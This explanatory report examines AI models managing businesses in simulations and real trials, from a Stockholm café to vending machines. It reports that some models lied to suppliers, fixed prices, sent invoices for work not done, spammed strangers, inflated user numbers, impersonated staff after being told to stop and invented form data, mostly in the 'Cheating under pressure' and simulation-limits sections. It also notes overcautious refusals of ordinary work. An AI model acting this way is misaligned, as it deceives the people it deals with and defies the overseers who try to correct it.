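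Fable 5 spent 88 per cent of its development money on hard-to-copy improvements for particular customer groups. Opus 4.8 spent 51 per cent, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt after 36 days on average, spent 11 per cent. The two Claude models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weak models did. These comparisons cover only a few models, so they suggest but do not establish what good management requires here.

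The scaffold also affects results. Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal one that erases the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, except for a file of notes. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the developers' own coding tools, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than with the minimal scaffold. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the tools' instructions were written for software engineering.

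In another test, no model finished a shortened, 50-day simulation with more than its starting balance. Delayed returns are a poor explanation, because an agent that knows its company will close on day 50 has little reason to make investments that pay off on day 100.

### The program that won

The program that beat all 16 models uses no AI when it runs. It sells three plans, at $12, $25 and $55, and targets one customer group throughout. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $200 a day on improving it for everyone. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. Once a week it may move server capacity up or down by one step, aiming for the cheapest level that recent usage would fill to 80 per cent. It spends 5 cents per subscriber per day on support, with a minimum of $100 a day. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising.

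It does no market research, ignores social media and never negotiates with business customers. But its rules spend quickly enough to use up nine-tenths of the company's capital in about 130 days if no revenue came in, before counting the cost of servers and support.

The program had two advantages over the models. It looks up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's own table, whereas an agent has to work this out from sales records. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the program, with different combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits, and kept the one that earned the most on the same random seed they used to test the models. Its $15.76 million is therefore the best of 24 attempts with one set of market events, and it might do much worse with another.

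Early press coverage ranked the program fourth, not first. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* said it beat nearly all the models. According to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, Fable 5 finished its best run with $47.1 million. However, Fable 5 did not do all of that work itself. Chen and colleagues explained on the project's web page that one of its three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, some requests that Fable 5 refused went to Opus 4.8 instead.

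In the July version, the best of the three reported Fable 5 runs earned about a quarter of the June figure. GPT-5.5's result also fell, from above the program's in June to $33,260 in July. Fable 5's refusals can't explain GPT-5.5's drop, so Chen and colleagues probably changed the simulator or its settings. The paper's abstract still describes the older results, in which GPT-5.5 made a profit.

As a rough guide to the remaining headroom, Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with as much as $2.2 billion, far above even the program's result. They don't present this as a strategy anyone could carry out. The plan behind the estimate costs $2.16 billion over 500 days, or $4.3 million a day on average, and the company starts with $1 million. It could spend at that rate only after growing for a long time, so the true ceiling must be lower.

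### Start-ups, football clubs and vending machines

Results from other simulations are similarly mixed. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a simulated start-up with $200,000 and a year to run it. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more money than they started with. Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million. Two more models made a profit on average, and the other seven lost money.

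The agent earns money by accepting contracts and assigning staff to them. About a third of the contracts come from clients who add work after the agent has accepted. The agent then usually misses the deadline and pays a penalty of 35 per cent of the fee. These clients offer good fees and can't be identified in advance, so the agent has to notice that their contracts keep failing. It sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in its notes. In two-thirds of the runs, the notes contained no list of clients to avoid. Clients who added work caused 47 per cent of bankruptcies.

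Fewer runs survive over a longer period. In EnterpriseArena, Yi Han and colleagues had models manage a company's finances for 132 months, and only 16 per cent of runs lasted to the end.

Models survived much better in a football simulation. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a club for 20 seasons against 15 clubs run by scripts. All clubs choose their players with the same budget. The manager then trades players, negotiates wages, builds facilities, picks the team and reports to a board that can sack it. A sacked manager gets a few fresh starts, with a points penalty. Every model reached the end on all three random seeds, though the board sacked one small model in every run.

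Fable 5 came first with an average of 90.9 points. The worst model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 36.9, and a sensible hand-written script scored 17. Another script could see information that Fable 5 had to guess, such as players' true ability and the prices sellers would accept. It scored 95.5, though it did not manage perfectly.

Wang and colleagues also tested six people who had never played before. The board sacked four for good, and all four scored below the hand-written script. The other two finished with 74.6 and 60.0 points, and the better one beat three of the 15 models. The points scale is logarithmic, so if Fable 5's 16-point lead over the best person came entirely from the part of the score that measures added value, it would have added about five times as much value. But these people were beginners, and some spent only an hour or two on the 20 seasons.

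In 2024, before FM-Bench, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, run a simulated car company, and compared it with 344 people. GPT-4o beat them on most measures, but after sudden shocks to the market, the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best human players. Today's models are far more capable, but the six beginners in FM-Bench are too few to show whether these models handle shocks better than people do.

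Andon Labs publishes averages over several runs of the vending machine simulation Vending-Bench 2, so its results are a better guide to expected performance than a list of best runs. Each model starts with $500 and has a year to buy stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in late September, puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428.

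Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra made. The best AI score has been rising by $822 a month. At that rate, AI would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though few trends in AI have stayed linear for that long. Most people who tried the task would presumably make much less than $63,000, which is an estimate for a good strategy rather than a human baseline.

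Models' rankings as managers differ between simulations. Fable 5 leads CEO-Bench and FM-Bench, but it made only about $5,700 running a simulated vending machine, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 made $8,314. GLM-5.2's best run in CEO-Bench ended with $54,327. Opus 4.8 came third in CEO-Bench and twelfth in FM-Bench. If these simulations all measured one general ability to manage, we would expect the rankings to be more alike.

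### Mistakes that recur

Many models hold on to cash when they should invest it. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to wait and spend less, yet even its best run ended with only $70,620 of the original million. In FM-Bench, models that kept more idle cash tended to score lower. In a version where the models competed with one another, Opus 4.8 noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and noted much the same in year 19, but it finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

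Other models spend too much. Grok 4.20 used up $1 million in CEO-Bench, spending an average of $28,000 a day, and one model in FM-Bench went insolvent because its wages exceeded its revenue. Both mistakes come from misjudging how current spending will affect income months later.

Models also learn little from their own records. In FM-Bench, each seller has a hidden minimum price, which rises whenever the seller rejects a bid. The script that could see these prices needed one offer per signing. Fable 5 needed nine, the typical model 30, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 73. Wang and colleagues found that no model had worked out where the true prices lay, even after hundreds of rejections.

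This is evidence that people learn better from limited local experience, though it is weaker than it seems. A human manager who had lost hundreds of bids would surely start bidding differently, but the six human players also complained about bidding against a price they couldn't see. The model also starts a new conversation for each decision in FM-Bench, with its notes and a short summary of the club's situation, and it only sees old transfers if it looks them up.

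Keeping good notes is therefore part of the job, and some models do it badly in opposite ways. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notes and seldom removed anything, so outdated notes obscured the current situation. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote nearly everything each season, so no plan lasted long enough for it to carry out. Fable 5 kept its strategy and updated the details. In YC-Bench, using the notes was the best predictor of success. But the worst model in FM-Bench changed its notes about as much as Fable 5 did, so the content of the notes must matter more than how much a model changes them.

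Thinking for longer doesn't seem to help. Token use varied sevenfold among the models in FM-Bench and had no clear relationship with their scores. The people who finished made standing rules for themselves, dropped failing policies and built their own tools to track things the game didn't show.

### What simulations can measure

A simulation's great advantage is that researchers can repeat it. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model fees, so 100 runs would cost roughly $26,500. The runs could all use the same market or each use a different one. By contrast, nobody can rerun the history of any of the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' real-money trial with a different manager. The simulation's score is also exact and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the manager.

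Researchers can also change one part of a simulation to test its effect, for example by removing competitors, which they can't do for a real company. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from CEO-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, so competition is a large part of what makes the task hard for that model.

Short simulations can give misleading rankings. On one of FM-Bench's three seeds, the ranking after five seasons barely correlated with the final ranking (0.19). DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten seasons but finished twelfth. A bet settled a quarter of the way through could easily have paid the wrong person, and the number of trials it would need is a separate problem.

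The main weakness of these simulations is how much they simplify. CEO-Bench represents product quality as a single number, so an agent cannot come up with a good idea for a new product. The simulation also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. In YC-Bench, the manager cannot hire or fire anyone, and staff get a fixed raise after each completed contract, whether or not they deserve it. The footballers in FM-Bench do negotiate their wages, but they never turn their teammates against the manager. In all these simulations, the designers have already set the goals.

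A simulated score can also reward behaviour that would ruin a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol finished CEO-Bench with $11.3 million and no customers. That was a sensible way to maximise cash on day 500, but not to run a company that had to keep operating afterwards. FM-Bench partly prevents this by counting the squad's value and discounting large cash balances.

In Vending-Bench 2, language models play the suppliers, and some agents lie to them. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. The earlier Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games against other models. A real vending company that behaved like this could lose its suppliers or end up in court. But lying isn't necessary for success. Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money.

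Simulations may also understate what AI can do. FM-Bench has no real players or clubs, so that models cannot rely on memorised football facts. This makes it a fairer test of learning, but it removes one of AI's biggest advantages over people, namely its knowledge of how thousands of real businesses work. A human manager would also lose some useful experience in a fictional world, though probably less.

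The lack of human baselines is the easiest weakness to fix. CEO-Bench has none, so nobody knows whether $12.6 million is a good result for a person. One FM-Bench player took ten hours to finish. At $100 an hour, testing 100 experienced managers for that long would cost about $100,000, a small sum for companies that spend billions on AI. Without such a test, a model's score is mainly useful for comparing it with other models and with whatever program the researchers wrote.

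### Does losing to a simple program matter?

Losing to a program with a few fixed rules does not show that a model has little general problem-solving ability, because the program relied entirely on specific preparation. General problem-solving has to work without it. People who knew how the simulator worked chose the program's rules, tested 24 versions for 500 simulated days each (12,000 days in total), and picked the best. Each model had to run its company without a practice run. In Chollet's terms, the program has skill but no intelligence, because it cannot learn anything. Similarly, an index fund earns more than many fund managers without understanding companies better than they do.

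The result does count against the models as managers. They had the tools to follow almost the same plan as the program by choosing one customer group, investing heavily in it and leaving the prices alone, and that advice surely appears many times in their training data. The models had to find the best advertising channel themselves, but that disadvantage alone probably doesn't explain the program's lead. There seem to be only five channels, and an agent could split its budget among them for a few weeks and count the new customers. The models were also capable of sophisticated analysis. Opus 4.8 wrote code that sorted customers by how likely they were to cancel, but it still finished far behind a program that treats all customers alike.

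The program's result also shows that a manager can do well in CEO-Bench without general problem-solving ability. A later model could therefore beat $15.76 million without having this ability, and losing to the program doesn't prove that today's models lack it.

Simple rules do not always beat AI models. The hand-written script in FM-Bench lost to every model, even Haiku 4.5. The script had no information that the models lacked, and it traded in a market that reacts to what a manager does. When Wang and colleagues put it in a league with all 15 models, it was last sacked in the third season.

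A fairer contest in CEO-Bench would use random seeds that neither side had seen and change what customers want halfway through some runs. The models would also get 24 practice companies and could keep their notes. If the program still won, it would be hard to argue that current models are good at running this kind of company. If the models won after practising, their losses so far would reflect a lack of preparation more than a lack of ability, though a real company can't give a new manager 24 practice runs.

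## What has happened when AI managed real businesses and people?

AI agents have run a café, a shop, several vending machines and about two dozen online businesses. They have obtained permits, hired staff and built websites within days, but have attracted few customers, and almost all the businesses have lost money. The exception seems to be a vending machine in an office. None of these trials included human managers working under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the losses the AI agents caused.

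### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench is the newest trial and used the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to Faisal, each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models decided what to sell and could create more agents to share the work.

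The rules banned contacting strangers to sell them something. Each business had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. In the table, spending is the sum of revenue and losses.

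| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs concluded that it had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", though leaving all the money in the bank would have beaten all three models. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and would not agree to any website's terms of service for a business. It asked for human help 21 times in a trial that was meant to have none. It also turned away people who wanted to buy, because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly.

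As in CEO-Bench, a manager scored on the cash left at a deadline gains nothing from spending that pays off after it. In a 77-hour trial, that includes almost all of a new business's spending. Because GPT-6.2 Astra was cautious, it also learned very little about whether anyone wanted its products.

Claude Fable 5.2's results are more informative. Its revenue was $338 from same-day funeral programmes and $316 from reports that builders need for energy-code permits. The funeral business made only two sales and, by Andon Labs' accounts, had the largest loss of the fifteen, $503, so it must have spent about $841 of its $1,000 in just over three days.

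All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on one of Fable's advertisements, 1.7 per cent bought something, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7 per cent imply about 650 clicks. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales, and Fable's average sale was worth $63:

26 × $63 ≈ $1,640

Fable spent about $1,710 on its five businesses. If the extra orders had cost little to fill, it would nearly have broken even. The 4 per cent presumably comes mostly from established businesses with reviews and a reputation, so people might also fall short of it with a three-day-old website. Andon Labs thinks models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close, and Fable's figures support that.

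GPT-6.2 Astra failed to sell anything, although its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earns more than any other model in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. People who walk past a vending machine already know what it sells, whereas a model running a new website has to find customers. The models' longer trials suggest that they have the most trouble with finding customers.

### A café in Stockholm

An agent called Mona has managed Andon Labs' café in Stockholm since it opened in mid-April 2026, at first using Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

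Mona set up the café competently. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bakery wholesalers, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak by voice call and hired him because he had made coffee for four years.

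Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. The café had too much bread on some days, and on others Mona ordered it so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

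Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it. That would explain why Mona ordered too much of some things, but not the plan to cook eggs in an oven that would make them explode.

Mona had similar trouble with the building and the people in it. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A human manager would have foreseen the problem, or would at least have had to meet the driver in person. Mona was also inactive for most of the day. Business Today (2026) reports that it ran in cycles of about 30 minutes, in which it became active, handled its tasks and emails, and went dormant again.

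By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to see how another model would run the business. Grzelczak had found the Gemini version relaxed and open to ideas, whereas the new one counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. Despite the closer counting, most of the menu was unavailable on the day Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any. Mona did stop having sandwiches made in advance after Grzelczak explained that they went bad before anyone bought them.

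A screen in the café showed that its funds had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor in under three months, a drop of 94 per cent. Some of the money went on setting up, since the screen counted from 15 March, a month before the café opened. News reports in May gave the starting budget as $21,000, so the starting amount is not entirely clear. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported sales of more than $5,700 in the first few weeks.

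The café had lost another 715 kronor by lunchtime on the day of the June visit. If it lost that much every day, the remaining money would have lasted less than four weeks. The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more.

Business had not picked up by then. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Cheaper models would reduce that cost but would not bring in more customers. Ten customers spending 80 kronor each would bring in 800 kronor, which might pay one barista for five hours.

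### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs' other long trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. As of August, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and watched the shop through security cameras.

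Luna chose stock that few people wanted. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the stock about two weeks after the opening as a mix of household goods, games and books about AI. In September an SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the street gets plenty of foot traffic. To buy a can of Olipop soda, he had to ask Luna by telephone, and it replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes his account, also reports that the shop's balance had fallen to $60,000.

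The real loss may be larger than $40,000. Luna hired two full-time workers, who would cost more than $30,000 over five months even at San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour. Rent on a fashionable shopping street would add to that. Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs the staff, so it may be paying some of these costs from another account. Anyone betting on the shop's profit would first have to settle which costs count.

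It is also unclear how much Luna decides. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and staff schedule changes that no human approved beforehand. SFGate's reporter thought humans still had to rubber-stamp everything. Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran it himself alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. But he also called Luna a "decent manager" because it was flexible when staff needed time off.

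### Vending machines

AI managers have a longer record with vending machines and have improved most at running them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop, at first little more than a fridge, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By Anthropic's account, the first phase lasted about a month, and the shop's balance fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Landymore adds that it lied to customers and berated them.

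In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and customers. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this helped less than the required checks because the second agent was also too lenient. It approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

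Also in December, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded the AI running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that by June 2026 the vending machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", but he gave no figures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In a separate test, about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a letter that one of them had forged on a hotel's letterhead. That is a clear advance on giving away the whole stock six months earlier, though it was one test of a different agent.

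Vendo still could not cope with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases that it had not made, and bought everything the night before the conference, though the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said that agents do very well with a single task but struggle with a hundred in parallel, and a manager's workload is usually closer to a hundred. An office vending machine also avoids the problem that has kept the café and the shop empty, because its customers are in the same building and tell it what they would like to buy.

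### Supervising people

Luna's hardest personnel decision was about an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but the employee kept arriving late. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

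Petersson thought a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. Staff may count this patience in Luna's favour, but it came from forgetting the rules and was not a deliberate choice. The result also depended heavily on Andon Labs, which noticed the problem and told Luna where to look. Without that help, Luna might have kept sending warnings.

Controlled experiments give better evidence than anecdotes like this, though they cover only parts of a manager's job. In a 2025 study, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month after starting it.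 So Mona's success in hiring a good barista may not have been luck. Current AI can interview well, at least when a person makes the final choice.

Bing Bai and colleagues ran an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where half the workers received their lists of goods to collect from a machine and half from a person. Both groups' lists followed the same rule, so the machine was no better at allocating work. Yet the workers who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer and collected goods 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. People evidently don't always resent having a machine assign their work, and may even prefer it because a machine cannot have favourites.

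Siliang Tong and colleagues also found resentment among staff at a financial company who were given feedback on their calls. Those who got AI-generated feedback performed about 13 per cent better than those who got it from human managers, but telling staff that the feedback came from AI lowered their performance by about 5 per cent. A company could hardly hide from its employees that an AI was running it, even though an experimenter can hide the source of feedback for a few weeks.

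In the experiment closest to having an AI run a business, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average it made no difference to their revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8 per cent. Getting good advice seems to have depended on the owner's ability to ask the right question and recognise a bad answer, which an AI in sole charge of a business would have to do itself. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a newer model.

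None of these experiments gave an AI authority over a whole team for months. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind primer, Gonzalez (2026) describes research on AI in organisations as growing quickly but highly fragmented. Gonzalez gives the example of telling an agent to diversify a company's suppliers so as to cut its carbon footprint by a quarter without raising costs. Gonzalez thinks no agent available in early 2026 could fully do this, because it requires research, bids and negotiation with many other firms.

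### Cheating under pressure

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the worst conduct in any of the trials. In August the company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and emailed them so often that one complained of about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the company's earlier 24-hour trial with an iPhone app. GPT 5.6 Sol spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers to inflate the number of users, and encouraged them to buy the app.

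Better-supervised agents have also been dishonest. Mona signed emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again with another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. (The café's accounts do not support the title's claim that business boomed.) In Make Me a Million-Bench, Fable refused to enter a false birth date, but Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented ones on sign-up forms and also promised customers things it did not yet have.

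A dishonest manager can appear to perform better than an honest one until somebody complains. If even a few of Qwen's strangers had paid, it would have reported the highest revenue of the seven. Gemini 4 Neon got past forms by inventing dates, where a more honest agent would have had to ask a person for help. An organisation that employed such a manager would be legally responsible for its conduct, but a short trial that counted only cash would usually end before any legal consequences appeared.

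### An AI chief executive

Skyfall AI is a Toronto start-up whose founders previously built Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026, Skyfall announced a larger test, in which it would buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and put an AI in control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only legal duties, such as signing the purchase documents and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). The AI's target is to double the company's revenue within six months, and Skyfall has promised to publish its failures too.

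The trial cannot have a final result yet. Even if Skyfall had bought a company on the day of the announcement, the six months would not end until 20 January 2027. At the end of July, Skyfall was still planning the purchase.

An existing company would already have customers, which solves one problem. But doubling revenue is a poor target, because an AI with a large enough budget might simply buy the required growth of about 12 per cent a month. Fable's funeral business took in $338 in three days by spending two and a half times that amount. Profit after advertising would be a better measure. Skyfall would also need to know what the company would have earned under its old management, and it can't learn that from a single purchase. Buying ten similar companies and giving the AI five of them at random would allow a much more informative comparison, but would cost up to $10 million.

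UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) makes a different objection, that a company costing less than $1 million has very little organisation in it. It has no middle managers to garble a decision as they pass it down, and no team that has quietly stopped following a policy because nobody explained it. The chief executive of a large company spends much of the day getting hundreds of people to understand and accept decisions. Skyfall's software predicts how a decision will affect figures such as revenue and cancellations, but these don't show what employees believe or which rules they ignore.

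The objection is right that doubling the sales of a six-person software company would not show that an AI could lead a hospital. But UNLEASH also argues that such a success would only show that running a small software business was mostly administration. If every job that AI learns to do is reclassified as administration rather than leadership, no experiment could count against the argument.

Managing a small organisation is also a harder test than UNLEASH suggests. Luna failed to apply its own attendance policy to a staff of two or three, and Mona didn't tell a handful of baristas about 150 guests. Both were failures of communication, even though there were no middle managers. If AI can't yet communicate reliably with five people, there is little reason to expect it to succeed with 500. Small firms also matter in their own right, because about nine in ten American employers have fewer than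 20 employees, although most people work for larger ones.

### Would people have done better?

For Make Me a Million-Bench, hardly anyone would expect a new business to make a profit in 77 hours. Suppose that one in ten businesses run by people would manage it under the same rules. The chance that 15 of them would all lose money is then:

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

AI managers could therefore lose money in every business and still be as good as human managers. These losses would be strong evidence against them only if people usually made a profit that quickly, which seems very unlikely.

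Most figures on new businesses cover years, not days. About a fifth of new workplaces in the United States close within a year, but a business can stay open for a long time while losing money. The Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, which followed Americans who were trying to start businesses, is a closer comparison because it tracked profit. Only about a third of these people had reached an initial period of profit within six years. Many had other jobs and gave up early, so they are not a fair match for an agent that works day and night, but losing money at first is still normal for people who start businesses.

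This excuse is weaker for the café and the shop. They have had seven or eight months, and newspapers around the world have given them publicity that no ordinary café could afford. Setup costs explain a loss in May, but they don't explain why there were fewer than 10 purchases a day in November. A human manager who had ordered that many napkins would probably have been fired by then. But neither business was running on a model as good as Fable 5.2 when reporters described the mistakes. Andon Labs says the café isn't a commercial venture and exists to reveal how AI fails, so the company may tolerate losses that an ordinary owner would not.

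Some of the failures had little to do with management. In Bottleneck Labs' trial with the iPhone app, bot detectors kept GPT-5.6 Sol from posting on popular websites, it could not log in to advertising platforms, and a fault at the bank prevented it from using the card it had created. A person would have got past most of these obstacles in minutes. An employer who wants a working business has to count them against the AI, but a test of general problem-solving should leave them out, because being unable to prove that one is human is not a failure of reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to notice, though nothing prevented it from checking, that a web browser had used up all the computer's memory, which froze its work for three hours.

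The organisers have a commercial interest in the results. In September, Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform it runs its businesses on, to outside companies through a waiting list. Skyfall is developing the system it plans to put in charge. Petersson's praise for the vending machine therefore deserves more caution than Andon Labs' reports of exploding eggs, which don't obviously help its product, although funny failures do attract attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company, and admits that writing about it helps do that.

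The trials show that AI agents left largely to themselves can open a business quickly and cheaply, but then tend to forget what they have ordered and fail to attract enough customers. None of the trials, except perhaps the café, shows that ordinary people would have done better with the same money, tools and time.

Andon Labs could run this comparison with people for at most $28,500, which is less than the shop lost in its first five months. It would give 15 people $1,000 each and the same rules, and pay them $30 an hour for 30 hours of work within the same 77-hour period. Wages would come to $13,500, and the remaining $15,000 is the capital, which they might not lose.

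## Can management performance be measured well enough to settle a bet?

Giving people and AI models the same money, tools and time would allow a fair comparison, but a bet needs results that depend more on the managers than on their luck. Nobody can measure one manager of one company that precisely, but researchers can measure the average difference between two groups of managers if they assign the managers at random, include enough businesses and look beyond short-term profit.

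### Luck, industry and inheritance

Suppose an ice-cream company appoints a new manager and its profit rises by a fifth that year. The rise may be due to a hot summer or a good year for all ice-cream makers. A sales director who has been there for ten years may have won a big supermarket order, and freezers bought by the previous manager may have reduced waste. The new manager's decisions may have their largest effect three years later, when somebody else has the job.

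Researchers try to separate these influences statistically. In *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, Quigley and Hambrick (2015) collected 18,467 yearly results from 1,015 American companies, run by 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. They measured how much of the variation in return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns) was associated with the calendar year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. A chief executive gets credit or blame only if the company did consistently better or worse under them than the other three factors would predict.

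The share of variation in company performance attributed to the chief executive depends on the method. A sequential analysis adds the influences one at a time, with the chief executive last, so the chief executive is credited only with variation the others leave unexplained. A multilevel analysis estimates all the influences together and accounts for the grouping of chief executives within companies and companies within industries. The table shows the results for 1990–2009.

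| Share of variation in return on assets | Sequential | Multilevel |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Company | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| Chief executive | 15.7% | 22.9% |
| Unexplained | 46.7% | 54.9% |

A share of 15.7 per cent sounds small but is worth a lot of money. Return on assets had a standard deviation of about 11.6 percentage points in those years. Shares of variation are shares of the standard deviation squared, so the typical difference a chief executive makes is:

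√0.157 × 11.6 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The average company's return was only 2.35 per cent. But the same calculation gives 7.9 points for the unexplained part, which includes luck. A chief executive who is one standard deviation better than average will still have a worse year than an average one at a similar company about 34 per cent of the time. Over five years, the chance that the average one comes out ahead falls only to 18 per cent, even if each year's luck is independent.

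### How much of the effect is chance?

Markus Fitza, a management researcher, thinks much of the leadership effect found in these studies is luck. His 2014 study used results from the 1,500 largest American companies between 1993 and 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). A sequential analysis attributed 17.7 per cent of the variation to chief executives. Fitza then replaced every company's return with a random number and ran the analysis again, and chief executives still seemed to explain 13.3 per cent. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5 per cent was clearly distinguishable from chance.

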